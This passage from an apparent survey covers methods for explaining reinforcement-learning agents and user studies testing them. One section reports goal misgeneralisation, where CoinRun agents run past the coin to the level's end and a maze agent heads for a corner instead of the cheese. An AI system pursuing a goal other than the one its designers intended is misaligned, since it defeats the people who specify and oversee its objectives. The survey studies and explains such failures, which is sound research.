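Reward decomposition would be wrong here only if someone took it to describe how the robot decided. The rule "go Right if there is a parcel, otherwise go Left" is optimal for all eight combinations of the original features. A policy network could learn this rule and never use the floor sensor. The reward for the parcel would still be larger than the penalty for the wet floor, but the network would not compare them.

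### A fact the agent observes twice

Suppose the robot has a camera that detects the parcel and a scanner that detects its label, and the two always agree. There is a parcel half the time, and the robot goes Right when there is one and Left otherwise. Its policy might be to go Right when either device gives a signal, only when both do, or whenever the camera does. Nobody could distinguish these policies by watching the robot, because they differ only when the camera and the scanner disagree.

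The table gives the results for the camera and the scanner, in that order, when there is a parcel. Saliency here is how much the probability of going Right falls when a program switches off one signal.

| Signal required for Right | Saliency | Shapley, conditional | Shapley, marginal | Smallest change that leads to Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | Switch off both |
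| Both | 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | Switch off either one |
| Camera only | 1, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0 | Switch off the camera |

When either signal is enough, saliency gives both a score of zero, as it would with two identical parcels. The zeros are accurate for each change made alone, but the parcel still matters.

As in the road sign example, conditional averaging gives credit to an input that the policy may not use. Marginal averaging corrects that but can't distinguish a policy that needs both signals from one that needs either. Saliency is the only score in the table that distinguishes all three policies. The difference would matter if the scanner broke, because a robot that needs both signals would stop fetching parcels.

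However, the off-distribution objection applies to saliency and marginal averaging here, because the camera and scanner signals always match in training. A counterfactual search restricted to possible states avoids this problem, but it always returns the state with no parcel and neither signal. This counterfactual is correct for all three policies, so it doesn't show which signal the robot uses.

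Reward decomposition assigns 8.1 to the parcel regardless of how many sensors detect it, because there is only one parcel to collect. Reward attribution also identifies a single parcel at the end of the route. Both methods correctly explain the purpose of the trip but not the role of the sensors.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, created a similar situation in a maze game. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, so colour and shape always identified the same object. When they then put it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. By contrast, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually influenced later choices more than colour did in agents that had learned to reach objects such as red crosses.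 When two features coincide in training, it seems that one has to test which of them a network relies on.

### Agents that run past the coin

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to play CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts on the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 for reaching a coin, which ends the level. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

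This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation remains capable but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. To distinguish it from a loss of ability, Langosco and colleagues compare how probable the agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing some reward with how probable it would be if the agent were following a policy with no goal. In a small grid world, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's former location came from a goal-directed agent. For the path of a policy that had only memorised a sequence of moves, that probability was 0.07.

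Someone explaining the CoinRun agents' actions by the designer's reward would say that the agents are trying to reach the coin, because nothing else is rewarded. Watching the agents on the training levels could not refute this, since the coin is at the end of those levels. Trying to reach the coin and trying to reach the end also produce the same return there, so "it has the highest expected return" is equally true of both.

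*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that the wrong goal can survive training even when some levels separate it from the right one, if those levels are rare enough. If one level in a thousand separated them, an agent that always ran to the end would lose at most 0.1% of the available reward. In practice, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins wherever they were.

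Counting the coins an agent collects is a poor test of whether it is pursuing them, because many lie in its path anyway. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper, the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the standard agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The methods that test the policy should explain the action better than the designer's reward does, if they are applied to levels where the coin has moved. Deleting the coin should barely change the action, so the coin should have low saliency. The policy should take the same action in a counterfactual state with the coin elsewhere, and running the policy forward would show the agent at the end wall with no reward. On the training levels alone, conditional Shapley values could not separate the coin's effect from the wall's,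 because the position of one can be inferred from the position of the other.

### Goals that vary and goals left over from earlier training

An explanation that names a single goal may also be wrong. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied another of Langosco and colleagues' agents, a mouse trained in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right-hand corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse went to it in some mazes and to the corner in others. A statistical model that used three distances correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese in 82.4% of about 5,000 mazes. Always guessing that it would reach the cheese was correct in 71.4%.

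The straight-line distance to the cheese affected the agent's choice even after the researchers had controlled for the number of steps. This is odd for an agent that is supposed to maximise a discounted reward, because only the number of steps affects the return. No explanation based on the optimal Q-values could account for this effect.

An agent may also pursue goals from rewards it no longer receives. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach one coloured shape in a maze, or first one and then another. They then offered each agent a choice between two objects, for 276 pairs of objects. The choices were fairly consistent, and a single score for each object predicted which of the two an agent would choose more often for 89.73% of the pairs not used to fit the scores. But the scores depended on the whole training history. After training on a second object, agents still favoured features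 of the first, so an explanation that used only the latest reward would leave out part of what they were pursuing.

### Actors that do not follow the critic

The CoinRun agents have both an actor and a critic. Langosco and colleagues ran the critic on 950 images from different stages of the levels and found that its estimate was much higher at the end of a level. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. Decomposing the critic's estimate by type of reward would put all of it under "coin", the only reward type, even at the end of a level with no coin. That label would be misleading, even though the amount would match the critic's estimate.

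The actor's choices did not follow the critic's value estimates, either. These estimates were highest just in front of the end wall, but when the researchers made that wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the states with the highest estimates.

The methods can give different reasons for an actor-critic agent's action because the critic only guides the actor's training. Even a perfect decomposition of the critic's estimate would explain a number that the actor doesn't use to choose the action. An agent that takes the action with the largest Q-value, such as one trained with drQ, does not have this problem.

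### Editing a plan inside the network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull the boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays it well without a built-in model of the game, and asked whether it had learned to plan. They proceeded as follows:

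1. For each square, they recorded the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or "never" if it would not. They also recorded the direction from which the agent itself would next step onto the square.
2. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict these labels from the network's internal activity at that square. The probes did far better than others that used only the board, and the labels they predicted usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.
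3. They edited the plan by adding a probe's vector for a different label to the network's activity.

The edits test whether the network uses the plan. The researchers designed levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They wrote "never" onto squares along the short route and added the direction of the long route at its start. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, for these edits and for random vectors of similar size.

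| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Disturbing the network at random sometimes changed the route, but the probes' vectors worked much better in every layer. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the plan they decoded after the edit also followed the long route.

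These edits change neither the board nor the rewards, so an explanation computed only from those would stay the same even though the agent now acts differently. A saliency map of the edited network might change, but it would show only which squares affect the output, not that the agent plans to push a box left several moves later.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found the plan in a network of the same type without using probes. The network has 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square of the board, and 59 of them store planned routes. Erasing what these 59 had stored from the previous step lowered the proportion of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Rewriting the channels for the boxes' routes produced the intended change of action 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% using probes. For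 the agent's route, rewriting the channels worked 53.2% of the time and using probes worked 20.7% of the time. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes also rely on channels that merely correlate with the plan. Rewriting the channels for the next action worked 99.7% of the time, but this is weak evidence of planning because those channels are so close to the output.

The researchers also found that the agent usually takes short routes because its network completes them sooner. The network extends possible routes from the boxes and the targets a few squares at a time, and once a complete route has formed, it suppresses the alternatives. The obvious explanation based on the rewards is that a short route saves steps, since each step reduces the reward by 0.1, but the network does not appear to subtract anything for length.

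To test this, the researchers started the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and one 7, each two squares short of the target. Both reached the target, and the network chose the longer one because its signal was stronger. When the longer route had three squares to go and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one. The step cost presumably explains why training produced a network that usually takes short routes, but it does not describe how the network chooses between routes. Taufeeque and colleagues think the critic probably just counts the squares in the plan. If so, splitting its estimate into rewards and step costs would explain a by-product of the plan.

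Mini and colleagues edited the mouse's network in a similar way. Eleven of the 128 channels in one layer track the cheese's location, so the network stores that location several times. Changing one number out of 32,768 often sent the mouse to a different part of the maze. On a measure of how readily the mouse would go to a chosen square, editing one channel scored 0.647 and editing all eleven scored 0.695. Moving the actual cheese scored higher still, which suggests that other parts of the network also track it.

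This kind of evidence takes a lot of work to gather. Bush and colleagues had to guess which concepts to look for. Sokoban is also a favourable case, because the network's grids match the board. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main structures in four more networks, but they could not interpret 21 channels of the one they studied most closely. Moving the agent by one square sometimes changed its plan for no reason they could identify.

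AI agents can now do some of this work. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI agents the trained Sokoban agent and the research question, but no access to the web or to the original results. On average, the team rediscovered 75.8% of Bush and colleagues' findings. It was better at decoding the Sokoban agent's plan than at editing the plan to change the agent's behaviour.

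### Access, faithfulness and typical failures

The choice of method also depends on how much access a person has to the agent. Saulières distinguishes model-agnostic methods, which treat the agent as a black box, from model-specific ones, which work only for a certain type of policy. Someone who can only give an agent observations and record its actions cannot compute gradients or edit a plan. In the table, "outputs" means action probabilities or value estimates.

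| Method | Access needed | Faithful to | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | The network's weights | The output's response to tiny changes | Can miss what happens when a feature disappears |
| Saliency by alteration | Outputs for altered observations | The output's response to that alteration | Gives zero to both copies of a repeated fact |
| Shapley values | Outputs for many states, and how often each state occurs | The average output when some features are unknown | Credits features the policy never uses, or depends on impossible states |
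| Counterfactual states | The policy's actions in new states, and a way to produce those states | The policy in the original and the new state | Shows a state in which the agent does not take the other action |
| Counterfactual actions | A simulator or causal model | The environment and the later policy | Depends on an untested assumption about luck |
| Reward decomposition | Separate rewards by type, and usually retraining | The value estimates | Explains an estimate that the actor does not use |
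| Reward attribution | Transition probabilities, rewards and the policy | The route the policy takes, if the method follows it | Mistakes the designer's reward for the agent's goal |
| Plan editing | The network's internal activity, and a guess at what the plan looks like | The calculation inside that network | Changes the action by disturbing the network rather than through the plan |

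## What people can do with the explanations

In most user studies of these methods, people look at a game-playing agent with or without an explanation. Depending on the study, they then say what the agent will do next, what it is trying to achieve, or whether something is wrong with it. In many studies, people also rate how satisfied or confident they are, and those ratings often don't match how well they did.

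### Predicting the next action

Iyer and colleagues tested their object saliency maps on 40 people, who watched short clips of an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man. Each clip stopped just before the agent had to choose a direction. Half of the people then saw three frames from the end of the clip, and the other half saw saliency maps of those frames. The group with maps predicted the move correctly 58.0% of the time and the group with frames 56.5%, which is not a significant difference.

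The maps did matter in some clips. In one, the agent could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. Three quarters of the people with screenshots expected it to go for the cherry, as a human player might, but 60% of those with maps correctly predicted that it would go down. In another clip, the people with screenshots predicted better.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, also found that the value of an explanation depends on the situation. They built a simple strategy game in which the agent must attack one of four quadrants at each of 14 decision points. At each point, the 124 participants, who had no training in AI, predicted the attack and then saw what the agent did. Depending on their group, they also saw saliency maps, reward bars (which split each action's Q-value by type of reward), both or neither.

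No group improved with practice. At four of the decision points, at least 75% of the people without explanations were right anyway. Where the agent's choice was counter-intuitive, all four groups did no better than guessing. At three other points, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best. Having both seems to have been too much to take in, as people with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

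Madumal and colleagues had more success with their action-influence graphs. They showed 120 people clips of an agent playing StarCraft II and let them ask why it did or didn't take an action. People then predicted its behaviour in eight new clips, with 2 points for a correct answer and 1 for "I don't know", so someone who always answered "I don't know" would score 8 out of 16. The average score was 8.53 without explanations and 8.97 with sentences based on one of Khan and colleagues' templates. With explanations from the graph it was 10.90, significantly higher than either. But a person had drawn the graph, so part of what people learned was the designer's knowledge of the game.

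Results are similar for saliency maps of image classifiers. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* that the maps helped people learn some of the features a network was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images.

### Describing an agent's strategy and goals

After the last decision point, Anderson and colleagues asked people to describe how the agent made its decisions. The researchers marked the answers for four basic ideas, such as that the agent maximises its score. People who had seen both explanations scored significantly higher than people who had seen neither (p = 0.005, meaning that a difference this large would be very unlikely if the explanations had no effect). To separate the effects of the two explanations, the researchers compared everyone who had seen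 reward bars with everyone who had not, and found that the bars helped significantly (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.086).

The marking may have favoured the bars, because they show forecasts of the score. Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent maximises its score, 36 had seen the bars. The saliency maps helped people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die. Of the 15 people who noticed this, 10 had seen the maps.

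Septon and colleagues tested reward bars on 127 people with a motorway driving simulator and on 159 with Pac-Man. Participants ranked an agent's priorities, for instance whether it put speed before keeping to the right-hand lane. Reward bars significantly improved the rankings in both environments. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have favoured the bars, since people could often read the ranking off the chart.

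The bars were much less useful when the size of a part did not match the agent's priorities. One Pac-Man agent had a heavily weighted reward for eating blue ghosts, but ordinary pills are so common that they made up almost as much of the Q-value. Only 31% of people who saw the bars for a set of important states identified the ghosts as the higher priority, compared with 30% of people who saw videos of the same states without bars. The bars showed the size of each part but not its influence on the action, a distinction MacGlashan and colleagues make. They covered only the action the agent chose, so people could not see which part would change if the agent acted differently.

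These Pac-Man agents also learned with HRA, the rule that assumes a different future for each type of reward. The agents chose actions by adding up the parts, so the bars accurately showed the basis for each choice, but they were unreliable forecasts of future rewards.

The choice of states people see can matter more than the explanation shown with them. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues showed 133 people video summaries of three Pac-Man agents with different rewards. Some summaries contained typical moments of play, and others contained a varied set of important moments, when the actions' Q-values differed widely. Half of the groups also saw saliency maps over the videos. People were significantly better at picking the objects that mattered to each agent when they saw the important moments, but the maps made no significant difference. There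 was weak evidence that the maps improved people's written descriptions of a strategy, but only with the important moments.

Most people did not mention the maps when they justified their answers. Huber and colleagues suggest that highlights are hard to follow in a video. They add that a map of a game is harder to interpret than a map of a photograph, because the viewer also has to work out how the highlighted object affects the agent's later play.

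*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) used a similar task to test counterfactual screens with 81 people in three groups. Participants saw five states for each of three Pac-Man agents and chose the objects most important to the agent's strategy. They could earn one point per agent. The average score was 0.80 without counterfactuals, 1.18 with screens from Olson and colleagues' method, and 1.65 with screens from the GANterfactual-RL method. The difference between 0.80 and 1.65 was significant (p = 0.001).

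This result is surprising because many of the screens were wrong. When tested on them, the agents took the requested action only 46% to 59% of the time with the new method's screens and 20% to 28% of the time with those from Olson and colleagues' method. People may have learned by seeing which objects kept changing, even when the changes weren't enough to alter the action.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) directly compared four explanation methods in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with a different goal: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as soon as possible. Each of 100 people saw four explanations from each method and had to pick the agent's goal from the list, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

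People were right 53.0% of the time with a video of the agent in a similar situation from its training, and 34.9% of the time with a temporal reward decomposition summary of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps. They were right 28.7% of the time with a sentence naming the next action and 22.5% of the time with a SARFA map.

The reward summary worked well mainly for the agent trying to lose a life (50.5%), the only one with negative rewards. For the other three goals, people did little better than guessing. With SARFA, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that people and networks disagree about which objects matter for a goal, so people draw the wrong conclusion even from an accurate map. The video had an advantage because it showed the agent playing, while a map is a single image.

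### Finding a faulty agent

Olson and colleagues asked 60 people to compare two Space Invaders agents with almost equal scores, one of which could not see its own ship. Participants first watched a video of each agent and said which one was malfunctioning. They then studied 20 screens with counterfactuals and answered again. Half the participants saw generated counterfactuals, and the other half saw the closest recorded frame in which the agent had acted differently.

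The number of correct answers rose from 17 out of 30 to 27 with the generated screens and fell from 19 to 14 with the recorded frames, although that drop could be due to chance. Nobody had worked out from the videos which object the faulty agent could not see. Afterwards, 60% of the people with generated screens could identify it, as could 17% of those with recorded frames. Guessing would give 12.5%. The paper states in one passage that both kinds of counterfactual significantly improved detection, but its table contradicts this for the recorded frames.

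The generated screens were useful even though most were unfaithful as counterfactuals. *GANterfactual-RL* reports that when Olson and colleagues' method was tested on the same two agents, they took the requested action on only 17% and 18% of the screens. (Samadi and colleagues' figure of 100% for Space Invaders was for a different agent.) But the screens correctly showed the faulty agent's ship never moving. In the recorded frames it could be anywhere, which hid the fault.

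Saliency maps also helped people spot a planted fault. Greydanus and colleagues showed non-experts videos of a Breakout agent that had learned to rely on hint pixels. Everyone first watched the videos without saliency maps, and 67.7% thought the agent mainly used the ball. When they watched the same videos again with maps, 67.7% identified the hint pixels, though the second viewing itself may account for some of the change.

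Anderson and colleagues' agent had an unintended fault. Its Q-values, even for attacks on enemies, included large penalties for damaging friendly units, although the trained agent attacked friendly units only when it had no other option. The learning rule caused this by taking account of the random moves the agent made during training. Only eight people noticed the fault. All eight had seen reward bars, which made it visible, but most people who saw the bars missed it.

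Faults may be harder to recognise than good behaviour. In *xSRL* (2024), 270 people answered questions about safe and unsafe agents in a navigation task. With explanations of single states, 69% of answers were correct for safe agents and 48% for unsafe ones. With explanations of the whole policy, the figures were 74% and 60%. Combining the two gave 77% and 60%, so adding explanations of single states did not improve accuracy for the unsafe agents, where a mistake would matter most.

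### Solving a problem and taking advice

An explanation can also help people with their own tasks. Puri and colleagues gave forty chess players of intermediate to good club strength fifteen puzzles each, with either no saliency map or one of three kinds. The table shows the results.

| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 77.5 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67.0 seconds |
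| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.8% | 71.0 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues' method | 24.6% | 102.3 seconds |

SARFA's map helped players, but the other two maps hindered them. Players with the worst map solved fewer than half as many puzzles as players with no map, and took longer. The paper's text nevertheless describes that map as marginally better than none. Puri and colleagues observed that Greydanus and colleagues' method often confused players by highlighting pieces unrelated to the tactic.

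Each puzzle has one correct move and the maps explain Stockfish's move, so a good map works as a hint. The study does not test whether the players understood Stockfish, but such hints are useful for learning chess from a stronger player. Bad maps did harm because players who relied on them were looking at the wrong pieces.

*Automated Explanations for MDP Policies*, by Khan, Poupart and Black, describes a test of their course advice on 37 students, each of whom rated three recommendations. In 71% of the 111 cases, the student said the explanation gave them extra information that helped them decide. In 59%, the student understood the explanation without further information. Students initially disagreed with 26 of the recommendations, and the explanations changed their minds about nine of those.

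The study had no group without explanations, and nobody checked whether the students chose better courses. A change of mind isn't necessarily an improvement, because the model rewarded only progress towards a degree, and students wanted it to consider their interests, their career plans and the difficulty of the courses. Khan and colleagues report that most of those who still disagreed wanted a more elaborate model, so explaining the existing one could not have answered their objection.

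### Satisfaction, confidence and trust

People may do better with an explanation even if they don't like it. In Septon and colleagues' motorway study, reward bars improved people's rankings but had no effect on their confidence or satisfaction. In the *GANterfactual-RL* study, people shown Olson and colleagues' counterfactual screens understood the agents better than people shown no counterfactuals, but were significantly less satisfied (3.20 against 3.77 out of 5). Several people complained about visual flaws in the generated images.

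All 60 people in Olson and colleagues' study said they found the explanations useful, including those in the group whose accuracy fell.

Towers and colleagues asked people how confident they were in each answer. The table shows how often people were correct overall, the share of answers they marked "confident" or "very confident", how often those answers were correct, and how people rated each explanation, from 1 to 5, for helping them understand the goal.

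| Explanation | Correct | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Rated understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards over time | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| SARFA map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

People were confident in almost half of their answers with SARFA, and those answers were no better than guesses. They rated the sentence about the next action nearly as highly as the video, although it helped them far less. They gave the reward summary the lowest rating, but their answers with it were the second most accurate. Asking users which of these methods they understood best would therefore be a poor way to rank them.

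Ratings of trust are even harder to interpret, because more trust is an improvement only if the agent is trustworthy. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* describes an experiment with 70 people that tests whether explanations help them find the causes of an agent's failures and, separately, whether they trust the agent more. Higher trust in an agent that has just failed would not necessarily be a good result. *ReShap* (2026) also separates understanding from trust, but it measures trust by asking people to rate clips of two policies on a five-point scale, and a higher rating is not necessarily an improvement there either.

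A better test is to have people choose between agents. In the *GANterfactual-RL* study, people decided which of two agents should play on their behalf, either to score more points or to survive longer. Neither kind of counterfactual improved their choices. The researchers point out that choosing well also requires knowing the game. An aggressive agent that hunts blue ghosts can outscore one that survives longer, though people often assume the opposite. Madumal and colleagues' explanations improved people's predictions but produced no significant difference in trust.

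### Comparing the families

The table lists the tasks on which each family did and did not help people. Shapley values are missing because none of these studies tested them.

| Family | Helped with | Did not help, or did harm |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | Noticing that an agent relies on hint pixels; solving chess puzzles (SARFA) | Predicting moves in Ms. Pac-Man; naming an agent's goal (SARFA); solving chess puzzles (the two older methods) |
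| Counterfactual states | Finding an agent with a blind spot; picking the objects that matter to an agent | Choosing an agent for a task |
| Action-influence graphs | Predicting actions in StarCraft II | Raising trust |
| Reward decomposition by type | Ranking priorities; describing how an agent decides | Recognising a priority that makes up little more of the Q-value than another |
| Reward decomposition by time | Recognising an agent with negative rewards | Telling apart agents with positive rewards |
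| Reward attribution | Course decisions, according to the students | Predicting actions in StarCraft II (simplified templates) |

*GANterfactual-RL* compares the families using scores from three studies in which people answered questions about agents' strategies. It reports 37% of the maximum score for saliency maps, 50% for counterfactual screens and 60% for reward decomposition. (Its own average of 1.65 out of 3 for counterfactual screens would be 55%.) The tasks differed, so some of the gap between 50% and 60% may come from the questions. In the reward decomposition study, Septon and colleagues offered three answers to each question, so guessing would be right a third of the time. In the counterfactual study, people without any explanation scored 27%.

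The explanations also differ in how much of the answer they contain. Reward bars display the quantities that people have to rank, and a video shows the behaviour. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), new explanations helped people predict what a search-and-rescue team would do, but for some questions the explanation described the tasks that could come next. *CausalXRL* has a different problem, because in its prediction task people without explanations could look back at earlier states of the game, while people with causal models could not. Any difference between those groups could come from the models or from the missing states.

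Most groups were also small. Iyer and colleagues had 20 people in each group, and the group with the best counterfactuals in the *GANterfactual-RL* study had 23. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) divided 38 people into groups of 14, 14 and 10, and its researchers expected to detect only large effects. With groups this small, finding no significant difference is weak evidence that an explanation doesn't help.

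Nearly all the agents played simple games, and most participants were lay people who had spent less than an hour with the explanation. Khan and colleagues' students were an exception, because the advice concerned a decision they really face. The chess players' relevant skill was in chess, not reinforcement learning. None of these experiments tested developers on their own agents, although debugging is one of the main reasons for explaining an agent. Most people who saw reward bars in Anderson and colleagues' study missed the agent's fault, but Juozapaitis and colleagues used the same kind of bars to discover the influence of shaping rewards in Lunar Lander. Developers know the reward function and can test their suspicions with experiments, so they may get more out of an explanation than these results suggest.
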